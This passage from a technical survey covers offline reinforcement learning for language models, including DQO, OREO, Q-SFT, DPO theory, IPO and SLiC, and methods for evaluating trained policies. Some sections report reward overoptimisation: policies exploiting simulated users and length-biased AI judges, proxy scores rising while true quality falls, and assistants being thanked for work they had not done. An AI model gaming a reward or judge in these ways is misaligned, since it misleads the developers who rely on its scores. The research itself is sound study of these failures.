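value loss = w · (G(s) − V(s))²

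The weight w is the importance weight of the whole reply, capped at about 2.72. G estimates the future reward minus the KL penalty. When the setting λ is 1, G comes entirely from the rest of the logged reply. When λ is below 1, G also bootstraps from the value network's estimates for later positions.

The best results came at λ = 1. Lowering λ to 0.95 cut the accuracy of Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 63.9% to 60.2% on GSM8K and from 24.9% to 22.6% on MATH. At 0.95, the average target covers only about 20 tokens before relying on the value network, so nearly all the early targets in a 200-token solution are bootstrapped.

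Removing the importance weights lowered Gemma's GSM8K score to 58.7%. Adding rewards for correct intermediate steps raised Gemma's score to 65.0%, but the researchers generated 20 new completions from each partial solution to calculate those rewards, so this variant needs data beyond the original log.

### OREO: learning a policy and a value function together

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, start from the same soft Bellman condition. Their method, OREO, adds it up from token t to the end of the reply. The intermediate values cancel, leaving one error per token:

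e_t = V(s_t) − R_t + β · Σ log(π(a_i | s_i) / π_ref(a_i | s_i)), summed over tokens i from t onwards

R_t is the reward still to come. The value network minimises the average of e_t². The policy minimises it too, but at each position only the current token's log ratio receives a gradient. A small KL penalty stabilises training. The value target contains no later value estimate, so OREO, like DQO at λ = 1, avoids bootstrapping. DPO uses the same sum only from the start of the reply, so it has no separate target for each token.

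In the main experiments, both methods used solutions that a program had marked right or wrong. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, and DQO's results are for greedy decoding.

| Method and model | Test | Filtered fine-tuning | DPO | DQO or OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO, Qwen2 7B | GSM8K | 84.2 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| DQO, Qwen2 7B | MATH | 49.8 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| DQO, Gemma 7B | GSM8K | 53.6 | 57.9 | 63.9 |
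| DQO, Gemma 7B | MATH | 21.7 | 22.6 | 24.9 |
| OREO, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | GSM8K | 74.9 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| OREO, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | MATH | 50.3 | 49.2 | 52.5 |
| OREO, DeepSeekMath 7B | GSM8K | 83.6 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
| OREO, DeepSeekMath 7B | MATH | 47.2 | 47.2 | 49.2 |

DQO's gains are modest. It tied with DPO on Qwen2. On Gemma, the whole-reply method DRO scored 60.6% and 24.6%, closing much of the gap between DPO and DQO. When Wang and colleagues reimplemented DQO on their 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 75.1% and 49.4%, close to filtered fine-tuning.

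OREO's advantage was larger in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out tasks through text commands. In unfamiliar rooms, OREO completed 79.1% of the 134 test tasks, compared with 69.4% for DPO and 68.7% for filtered fine-tuning. This is about 13 more tasks than DPO completed. In familiar rooms, filtered fine-tuning completed 79.3% of tasks, close to OREO's 80.7%.

The value network can also guide generation. In one example, its estimate fell from 0.816 to 0.385 after an addition error. At OREO's β of 0.03, the soft Bellman condition would require a log ratio of about −14 for that step, but the trained policy's probabilities had shifted much less. The value network had therefore learned information that the policy had not. A search that used the value network to keep the seven most promising partial solutions at each step raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 17.9%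 relative to greedy decoding, but required generating 49 continuations per step.

### Q-SFT: Q-learning as weighted fine-tuning

Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, blame two things for Q-learning's disappointing results in large language models. Squared-error training towards moving targets is unstable, and a new value head starts from random weights, so it makes no use of the model's pretrained next-token probabilities. Q-SFT keeps those probabilities and trains them with a weighted cross-entropy loss, after scaling the rewards so that their total lies between 0 and 1:

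y = r + γ · max over a′ of p(a′ | s′) / π_β(a′ | s′)

loss = −y · log p(a | s) − (1 − y) / (N − 1) · Σ log p(a′ | s), summed over all tokens except a

N is the vocabulary size, π_β is an ordinary imitation model, and p starts as a copy of the pretrained model. If a token makes up 40% of the logged choices and its target y is 0.5, p settles near 0.20. Dividing by 0.40 recovers the value, 0.5, which is used to compute the previous step's target. This division can overestimate the value of rare tokens. When half the weight is spread over a vocabulary of 50,000, the last term alone gives each token a p of about 0.00001. If π_β for a token is 0.000001, the ratio is 10, although no true value exceeds 1. An implementation therefore needs to restrict the maximum to tokens that are reasonably likely under π_β.

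Hong and colleagues prove that, for tokens of non-negligible value, the estimate p lies between π_β · Q and Q, so it is pessimistic. This can skew decoding toward common tokens, because Q-SFT multiplies the imitation model's probabilities by exp(β · p). Suppose a common token makes up 90% of the data and has a Q-value of 0.2, while a rare one makes up 10% and has a Q-value of 1. Their p values are about 0.18 and 0.10, so decoding favours the worse token even more than imitation does.

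Q-SFT did well against ILQL. With a 345-million-parameter GPT-2, it averaged −13.1 on Twenty Questions, which deducts a point for each wrong question, compared with −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for imitation. Q-SFT and ILQL scored almost the same on Wordle. Across six kinds of ALFWorld task, with images as well as text, Q-SFT succeeded 22% of the time on average, compared with 14% for imitation and 10% for ILQL. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Q-SFT scored 0.63 and an offline version of ArCHer scored 0.57. In a test that used a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, Q-SFT's lead over ILQL grew with model size. Hong and colleagues did not compare Q-SFT with Monte Carlo values, which had beaten ILQL at Twenty Questions in LMRL-Gym.

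### Phone agents and frozen models

*Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for bootstrapping in realistic agent tasks. Its agent operates an Android phone from screenshots, and each action is a complete command, such as a tap at a given point. The method first fine-tunes a vision-language model to predict whether an action will visibly change the screen, then freezes the model and trains a small Q-network on its internal features, using about 1% of the parameters. Finally, the policy samples 16 candidate actions for each logged screen and learns to imitate the highest-valued one if its advantage is positive.

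Trained on 1,296 logged attempts at web-shopping tasks, Digi-Q succeeded 58.0% of the time. Filtered imitation reached 43.8%, and the best earlier offline method reached 47.6%, or 57.3% when it could also practise online. Replacing bootstrapping with Monte Carlo values cut Digi-Q's success rate to 37.5%, and skipping the first fine-tuning stage cut it to 31.9%. Advantage-weighted regression with the same Q-network scored 19.4%, below the 25.0% scored by the policy that produced the data. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged success on 96 test instructions, so the figures are somewhat noisy, but the gap between bootstrapping and Monte Carlo values is large.

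Another approach leaves the main model unchanged. *Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) uses a small value network to steer GPT-4. Using a version of implicit Q-learning, the network learns from logged attempts how likely a described outcome is, given the situation and the agent's plan. At each turn, a language model describes two good and two bad outcomes, the network rates their likelihood, and GPT-4 can revise its plan in response.

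This raised the success rate on WebShop from 27% to 48%, the win rate in Avalon, a game of hidden roles, from 21% to 47%, and the average gift from simulated donors from $0.54 to $0.87. When GPT-4 saw only a single number for the plan's chance of success, the results were 27%, 25% and $0.53, almost no better than without a value network. The experiment did not test letting the network choose among several plans, so it shows only that GPT-4 made little use of the number.

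### Critics for coding agents

Recent work on coding agents mostly trains critics that judge or advise, and few of these are strictly value functions. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on logs of developers working with agents. They split the logs into 151,837 segments, each covering one request and the work that followed. The outcome label was the share of a segment's code that survived into the final merged version, but only 4% of segments had this label. To use the rest, they had another model label 24 features, such as insufficient testing, and trained the critic to predict both these features and success.

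Choosing the attempt a critic scored highest out of eight raised the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, by 15.9 percentage points over a random choice, on tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed. Critics trained only on benchmark runs did no better than guessing on real outcomes, ranking a successful segment above a failed one 45–48% of the time.

Even finished attempts are hard to judge. After reinforcement learning, the verifier in *SWE-Critix* (2026) correctly judged 78% of 43,445 coding attempts, while always giving the more common verdict would have been correct for 66%. A value function has less information because it must predict success from an unfinished attempt.

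A frozen agent may benefit more from written advice than from a score. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to comment on an agent's work every few steps. The critics improved six larger coding agents by 5.6 to 16.0 points on SWE-bench Verified. They learned from a stronger model's comments and from preferences between their own comments. Training did not filter those comments by whether the task succeeded, so the gains don't depend on a learned estimate of future reward.

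### Why most reasoning training dropped value networks

Yang and colleagues find that methods without value networks now dominate reinforcement learning for language models, and that bootstrapping has been little explored. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the current model writes several answers to a problem and a checker scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so before that division the correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and the others get −0.25.

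The group average is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.11 in this example, but it needs no training and always reflects the current model. A value network may be as large as the policy and must be updated as the policy changes. GRPO's drawback is that it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Developers can often accept this because new answers take little compute to generate and checkers are reliable. The approach also works for agents when software can reset the task. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes DeepSWE, a coding agent trained with verified task completion as its only reward, and Qwen3-Coder, which was trained in 20,000 environments at once.

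Logged conversations rarely include groups of answers to the same prompt, because a company can't ask a customer to have the same conversation 16 times. Offline values are therefore most useful where new attempts are expensive or impossible, and the decline of value networks in mathematics is weak evidence about those cases. Some methods combine offline and online training. For example, A*-PO, described in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), estimates the optimal values offline and then trains online with a single new answer per prompt instead of a group.

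### Bootstrapping errors and thin data

A value function can fail because of bootstrapping or because it had too little data, and the remedies differ. Bootstrapping errors grow with the number of steps. If each update leaves a value too high by 0.002 and there is no discounting, the error reaches 0.4 over 200 tokens and 0.02 over ten turns. DQO becomes less accurate when λ is below 1, which fits this pattern. ILQL's weakness in the guessing games probably has a similar cause, since 100,000 conversations is a fair amount of data for such narrow tasks. In both cases, longer returns, whole-turn actions and better features are more promising than more logged data.

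Limited data causes other failures. The coding critics trained on benchmarks had too few examples of what real users ask for. In Digi-Q, Monte Carlo values were noisy because each attempt supplied only one outcome. Bootstrapping helped by sharing information between attempts that passed through similar screens.

A developer can often tell whether poor value estimates come from bootstrapping or from too small a log by training Monte Carlo and bootstrapped values on the same log and checking their predictions on held-out attempts. Setting τ = 0.5 makes both estimate average outcomes. If the bootstrapped values are accurate near the end of an attempt but poor at the start, while the Monte Carlo values are reasonable throughout, bootstrapping is the likely cause. If both are poor and improve as the training set grows, the log is too small.

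## Direct preference optimisation as offline learning of an implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a value network nor a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model can learn from a fixed set of comparisons with a loss almost identical to the one used to fit a reward model. The policy itself serves as the reward model. The derivation is short, but it establishes little about replies that nobody compared.

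### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the usual objective of RLHF, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a given prompt, the best policy π* has the same form as in advantage-weighted regression, with the reference model in place of the behaviour policy:

π*(reply) = π_ref(reply) · exp(r(reply)/β) / Z(prompt)

Z is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it for text. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the optimal policy:

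r(reply) = β · log(π*(reply) / π_ref(reply)) + β · log Z(prompt)

The last term depends only on the prompt. Direct reward optimisation trains a value network to estimate it, whereas DPO makes it disappear by comparing two replies to the same prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters, so the Z terms cancel:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β · log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) − β · log(π*(b)/π_ref(b)))

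Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The final step puts the model in training, π, in place of the unknown π* and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β · log(π(l)/π_ref(l)))

The implicit reward is β · log(π(reply)/π_ref(reply)). To compute the loss, a program adds up each reply's token log-probabilities, once under the trained model and once under the reference model.

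Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by how badly the implicit reward ranks the pair. The weight is 0.88 if the implicit reward is two points higher for the rejected reply, and 0.12 if it is two points higher for the preferred one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

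In the original DPO paper's tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

### Why no second training stage is needed

In ordinary RLHF, fitting the reward model is only half the work, because a policy must then be trained against it. DPO can stop after the first half. Write r̂ for the implicit reward of the trained policy π. For any other policy p,

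E[r̂(reply)] − β · KL(p ‖ π_ref) = E[β · log(π/π_ref) − β · log(p/π_ref)] = −β · KL(p ‖ π), with replies drawn from p

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π is the best policy for r̂.

This holds for every language model, even a badly trained one, because the policy defines r̂. The policy therefore always fits its implicit reward perfectly, but that reward may be a poor one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, adding a suitable term that depends only on the prompt turns any reward function into the implicit reward of some policy. The added term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

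### Where the assumptions fail

Direct preference optimisation is equivalent to RLHF only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the network can represent the optimal policy, and the comparisons determine the relative reward of every reply the reference model could give.

Real preferences need not follow the Bradley-Terry model, even when people rank replies consistently. Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Under the model, each result implies a reward gap of one point, so A should beat C by two points, or 88% of the time. If raters choose A over C only 80% of the time, no reward function fits all three results. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this misfit by adding up the log-odds around the triangle formed by A, B and C. The sum here is 1 + 1 − 1.39 = 0.61, whereas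 under Bradley-Terry it would be 0. The paper shows that a larger network can remove the error caused by limited capacity, but not the error caused by such triangles.

The second assumption fails because a network's weights tie the probabilities of different replies together. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three replies whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model makes them equally likely. A single parameter controls the policy, and raising the first reply's probability relative to the third's lowers the second's, relative to the third's, by the same factor. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third replies, so DPO sets the parameter to fit that pair. With β = 5, the probabilities become 40%, 27% and 33%. The best reply has become less likely, and the average reward has fallen from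 2 to 1.94, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. RLHF with the same policy would move the parameter the other way.

In the original DPO method, the comparisons are between replies from the reference model. Developers often reuse comparisons of other models' replies instead, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning a reference model on the preferred replies to reduce the mismatch between the model and the data. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts it as an advantage that the DPO loss does not depend on how the replies were generated. This makes old logs easy to reuse, but the loss also does not show whether the logged replies are unlike anything the policy would write. The same paper notes that there is no theoretical guarantee that lowering the loss raises expected reward.

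### Where the unseen probability goes

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred reply a probability of 0.20 and the rejected reply 0.30. All other replies share the remaining 0.50 and appear in no comparisons. With β = 0.1, the loss ranks some possible policies as follows.

| Policy | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | All other replies | Implicit reward gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
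| Reference | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.063 | 0.662 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.132 | 0.629 |
| C | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.955 | 0.063 | 0.662 |

Policy A is what a developer would hope for. Policy B has a lower loss than A, although it gives the preferred reply a quarter of its original probability and puts 93% on replies that nobody compared. Policy C has the same loss as A, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared replies. C's loss is the same whether the other 95.5% goes to sensible answers or to a single string of gibberish.

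Under policy B, the preferred reply has an implicit reward of −0.139. If the probabilities of the replies that people never saw all rose by the same factor, each of those replies has an implicit reward of 0.062, which is higher than that of the reply people chose.

The KL penalty in the original objective would have discouraged this. Policy B's KL divergence from the reference model is at least 0.45, compared with 0.03 for policy A if the other replies' probabilities rise in proportion. But DPO never computes that divergence during training, and uses β only to scale the log ratios of the two logged replies. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that DPO keeps the ratio between two replies' probabilities near its reference value without keeping each probability near its reference value.

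Each comparison that linked another reply to these two would fix another ratio of probabilities. Enough ratios would determine the whole policy, since the probabilities must add up to 1. No data set can do this for all possible text, so the outcome depends on how the network generalises and when training stops.

### The null-space argument

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, put the argument in terms of linear algebra. They write the policy as a vector of log ratios, log π − log π_ref, with one entry for each possible pair of prompt and reply. Each comparison becomes a row with +1 in the preferred reply's position, −1 in the rejected reply's position and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the row by the vector gives the difference in log ratios, which is all the loss uses.

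There are far more possible replies than comparisons, so many changes to the vector leave every product the same. These changes form the null space. One such change lowers the probabilities of all the compared replies to a prompt by the same factor. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, but raising the probability of a reply outside the data restores the total without affecting the loss. If the loss has a minimum, infinitely many policies reach it, and some of them put most of their probability on replies outside the data.

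Their smallest example has three replies and two contradictory comparisons. One rater prefers y₁ to y₂, and another prefers y₂ to y₁. Nobody has compared y₃. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the loss is lowest when the policy also gives them equal probability. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues list both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as minima. The second is a minimum only as a limit, because calculating its loss would require the logarithm of 0. But (0.0001, 0.0001, 0.9998) is a true minimum, as is any policy that gives y₁ and y₂ smaller nonzero probabilities that are equal. This correction doesn't change the conclusion, because a language model never gives a reply a probability of exactly 0.

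They also tested training in practice on a tree with three choices at each of three steps, which gives 27 possible sequences. A small recurrent network first learned to imitate three sequences, then trained on a single preference between two of them. They tried DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with β set to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, often concentrating it on a few, and the two compared sequences could lose much of theirs. The DPO results varied considerably between repeated runs, as one would expect if the loss does not determine the outcome. In some runs, the preferred sequence kept much of its probability.

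The researchers deliberately exaggerated the shortage of data in one comparison. The experiment shows that training can reach the undesirable solutions, but not how often this happens in a large pretrained model.

### Why preferred replies become less likely

In real training, the preferred replies often lose probability along with the rejected ones. *From r to Q* explains why a standard recipe makes this likely. Averaged over the reference model's own replies, the implicit reward is

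E[β · log(π/π_ref)] = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), with replies drawn from π_ref

The average implicit reward of the reference model's own output is zero at the start of training and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. If developers have fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred replies, those replies resemble its own output, so their average implicit reward should fall too. In an experiment with Reddit summaries, it fell after this fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the preferred replies' implicit rewards stayed above zero.

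A fall in the probability of preferred replies does not prove that training has failed, because the effect depends on which replies gain that probability. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that summaries improved at first as the preferred replies lost probability, and got worse only after a larger fall.

Direct preference optimisation can produce the opposite of what the developer wanted. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The paper traces the effect to pairs whose two replies have similar internal representations in the model. When both replies are similar refusals, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. Filtering out the pairs with the most similar representations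 largely prevented the damage. A developer who monitors only the gap between preferred and rejected replies would miss the problem, so developers should also track the log-probability of each reply and read fresh samples from the model.

### How DPO compares with offline reinforcement learning

DPO shares the basic difficulty of offline reinforcement learning. It trains on fixed data, so no new judgements correct the implicit reward it assigns to replies outside that data. It also has no pessimism, meaning that it does not lower the implicit reward of an unfamiliar reply for lack of evidence. Under policy B, that reward rose. χPO, a variant from Huang and colleagues, tries to add pessimism by changing the divergence.

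The cause of the failure is different, however. Q-learning and RLHF both search for high estimates, so they tend to find ones that are too high. DPO does not generate and score new replies during training. Unseen replies gain probability because the compared ones lose it and because all replies share the same network weights. The earlier calculation of how the best of ten noisy estimates misleads a policy therefore does not apply directly to DPO training.

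Because DPO has no separate reward model, it also lacks a check on the policy's outputs. In RLHF, the reward model may give gibberish a low score when the policy generates it, but DPO never evaluates such output.

DPO also lacks bootstrapping in the usual sense, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues argue that an implicit form remains. If we read the model's token scores as Q-values, each one depends on a value for the next state, and that value sums over all possible next tokens, including those absent from the data. With a small β, the sum behaves like a maximum. They suggest this could explain why a policy can be poor even when its implicit reward ranks logged pairs well. But they describe a relationship among the trained model's outputs and do not show that errors build up through repeated updates, as happens in Q-learning. The null-space argument explains the same observation more simply.

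### Reading token scores as Q-values

The token-level reading comes from *From r to Q*. It starts from the same soft Bellman condition as DQO and OREO. Adding that condition up over a whole reply gives

total reward = V(prompt) + sum of β · log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) over the reply's tokens

The two replies in a pair share the same prompt, so V(prompt) cancels just as Z did, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. One can therefore interpret a DPO-trained model as assigning an advantage to every token, even though people judged only complete replies. More generally, any language model's token scores are the optimal soft Q-values for some reward function.

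The paper illustrates this with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. The researchers changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management position. The implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model differed at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere. This suggests that the model had learned which words make a summary wrong, but the evidence is a single hand-picked example.

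The loss depends only on the total reward of each reply, so it does not require a sensible division of that reward among tokens. A two-token reply with token rewards of 0.5 and −0.3 has the same effect on the loss as one with 0.1 and 0.1, because both total 0.2. Any useful credit assignment has to come from patterns across many comparisons.

The derivation also assumes that the chosen token fully determines the next state. This assumption fails between the turns of a conversation, so the realised values differ from the expected ones and the intermediate terms no longer cancel exactly.

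The token-level view is useful for decoding because it implies that searching for the most probable reply under a DPO-trained model amounts to searching for high reward with a KL penalty. In a test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step raised the win rate by 10–15% over greedy decoding. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which the researchers interpret as overoptimisation. Decoding can therefore search for overrated replies even though DPO training does not.

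The same view connects DPO to ILQL's decoder, which multiplies an imitation model's probabilities by the exponential of an advantage. The ratio of a small DPO-trained model's token probabilities to those of its reference model can serve as a similar multiplier for a larger model's token probabilities.

### IPO and SLiC

DPO's logistic loss has a further weakness when each pair has only one recorded judgement. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that such data look like a 100% preference. Under Bradley-Terry, that implies an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy gives the rejected reply a probability of 0, whatever the value of β. The same problem can arise with three independent raters, who will all choose a given reply about half the time even if people would choose it only 80%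 of the time. RLHF is partly protected because reward models in practice don't fit such data perfectly, so their reward gaps stay finite.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the policy's probability of winning a comparison. They show that, when Bradley-Terry holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning, so an increase from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as one from 50% to 91%. Under IPO, the first increase counts for 0.9 percentage points and the second for 41. Minimising the resulting loss moves the gap between the two replies towards a fixed value instead of widening it indefinitely.

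Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) also limits the gap between the preferred and rejected replies, but it does so with a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the preferred reply leads by a set margin. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) showed that this method can learn from feedback collected for a different model, which they compare to offline reinforcement learning. The original version compares the replies' plain log-probabilities and adds a supervised term to keep the model close to its starting point. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), a later refinement divides the replies' probabilities by those of the reference model, which makes SLiC a hinge-loss version of DPO.

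With that refinement, all three methods use the same quantity, the implicit reward gap z. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) treats them as three standard classification losses applied to z, and notes that other convex losses would yield further methods. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap up. A negative number means that training reduces the gap.

| Gap z | DPO: −log σ(z) | IPO: (z − 1)² | SLiC: max(0, 1 − z) |
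|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −8 | 0 |

DPO's push weakens but never stops. SLiC's stops at a gap of 1, and IPO's reverses.

Because IPO's target gap is fixed, a policy can reach zero loss and still give the rejected reply a higher probability than the preferred one. If β is 0.5, the target is to multiply the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the rejected reply's by e², or about 7.4. When the rejected reply is 20 times as likely as the preferred one under the reference model, it is still 2.7 times as likely under a policy with zero loss. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that zero IPO loss leaves the pair in the wrong order whenever the reference model's bias towards the rejected reply exceeds the target margin.

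IPO also does not determine what happens to unseen replies. In the earlier example, with β changed to 0.5, the loss would be almost zero whether the compared replies had probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.10 or 0.05 and 0.01. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum, but only if the logged data cover every reply the reference model can produce.

### Which design choices matter

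*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses these methods without relying on the derivation from RLHF. It describes each method by its loss, the model used to normalise the policy's probabilities, and any extra constraint on the policy. It then bounds the KL divergence between the ideal policy for that setup and the one that training finds.

The bound depends on coverage and curvature. Coverage here means that a policy with small reward errors on the logged replies also has small errors on the ideal policy's replies. Curvature is how sharply the loss rises as the reward gap moves away from its best value. The squared loss has constant curvature, while the logistic loss flattens as the gap grows, so under the logistic loss a policy can change a lot while the loss barely changes.

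Agarwal and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, using Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. With DPO's logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 training steps and then collapsed. With IPO's squared loss, it peaked at about the same time and stayed at that level. By the end, the average difference in log ratios between preferred and rejected replies was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. DPO had therefore changed the odds between the two replies by a factor of roughly 5 × 10³¹. The logistic loss's curvature at that point was 0.00066, compared with 2 for the squared loss.

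Dividing by the reference model's probabilities mattered less. It gave a small but consistent improvement over plain log-probabilities with the squared loss, but both versions collapsed with the logistic loss.

The experiment covers one small model and one task, and a developer could have avoided much of DPO's collapse by stopping early. The preferred replies also lost probability under the squared loss, though much less. IPO is the safer first choice for a long training run on pairs with a single judgement each, but improving coverage still requires changing the data. Agarwal and colleagues recommend planning for coverage when choosing which replies to collect and compare.

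## Testing the trained model and detecting overoptimisation

A loss computed on logged replies doesn't measure the quality of the trained policy's own replies, so a developer needs a separate test. The test that takes the least effort reuses the log, but it rarely works for free text.

### What the log can show

An importance-weighted estimate multiplies each logged reward by its importance weight and averages the results, so it needs no new replies or ratings. In principle, it is right on average if the recorded probabilities are accurate and the log covers every reply the new policy might give.

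Importance weights become unusable on long text. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compared a model's first-turn and second-turn policies on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems. The average log ratio was only 0.13 per token but 142 per reply, which corresponds to a probability ratio above 10⁶¹. A common fix is to take the geometric mean of the token ratios, but *VESPO* (2026) points out that this introduces a bias. A 20-token reply and a 200-token reply with the same ratio per token get the same weight, although their true weights differ enormously.

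Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether smoother weights could fix the estimate. Their log contained Llama 3.3 70B's answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. They used it to evaluate an identical copy of the model, a version with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B and a deliberately unhelpful model. For the last three, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log. Even the identical copy, which should have reached nearly 100%, reached only 26% because the recomputed probabilities were unreliable.

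Smoothing raised the effective sample size above 80% for every policy, but the estimates put pairs of policies in the right order only 47% of the time, no better than chance. Smoothing evens out the weights but doesn't supply the replies missing from the log. Landesberg and Narayan also measured the share of logged replies that fell in the region containing 90% of a new policy's replies. This share was between 19% and 49% for the three policies that differed from the original. They recommend at least 70% before anyone relies on the log.

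Logs are more useful for evaluating a policy when it chooses from a small set of actions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) counts only the coach's choice of tool and style as an action. It caps importance weights at 50, and at most 0.29% of them reached the cap. It evaluates one turn at a time and makes no claim about a policy's long-run value.

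Another option is to learn a value estimate from the log. ENIGMA, the method in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021), predicts human ratings from a small set of recorded conversations without knowing the behaviour policy. Its predictions followed human scores much more closely than earlier automatic measures did. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained a critic on a fixed set of conversations, and its scores correlated strongly with human judgements in a trial with users. Both methods rely on learned values, so their estimates can still be wrong when the log has poor coverage.

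### New replies and their judges

Generating replies from a language model usually costs little compared with judging them, so a developer can run the trained policy on held-out prompts and spend most of the budget on judging its replies.

Testing a policy in conversation also requires someone to play the user. A simulated user can do this thousands of times, but a policy can learn to exploit patterns in the simulator's responses. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* reports that self-play scores correlate only very weakly with human ratings. Simulators are probably better at exposing crude failures, such as asking endless questions, than at ranking two competent policies.

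AI judges are fast but often favour long, elaborate replies. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, a cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, ranked pairs of policies correctly 90.9% of the time, but the 95% confidence intervals computed from its raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. They had a more trusted judge rate a small share of the replies, then fitted a curve that predicts the trusted rating from the cheap judge's score and the reply's length. This raised ranking accuracy to 94.4%, and with a correction for uncertainty in the curve, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

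The curve needs checking for each new policy, which takes about 50–200 trusted ratings. The curve overestimated the unhelpful model's quality by 0.31 on a 0–1 scale. The trusted judge was GPT-5, so these results show agreement with a stronger model, not with people.

Human trials come closest to measuring what a developer wants to know, but they need many comparisons. If people prefer the new model 55% of the time, a trial needs about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. Raters also can judge only what they see. Kongsilp's simulated customers, for instance, thanked assistants for work the assistants had not done.

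### The gold-reward experiment

Tracking overoptimisation throughout a training run would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

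They optimised with reinforcement learning, using PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n does not change the model's weights, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

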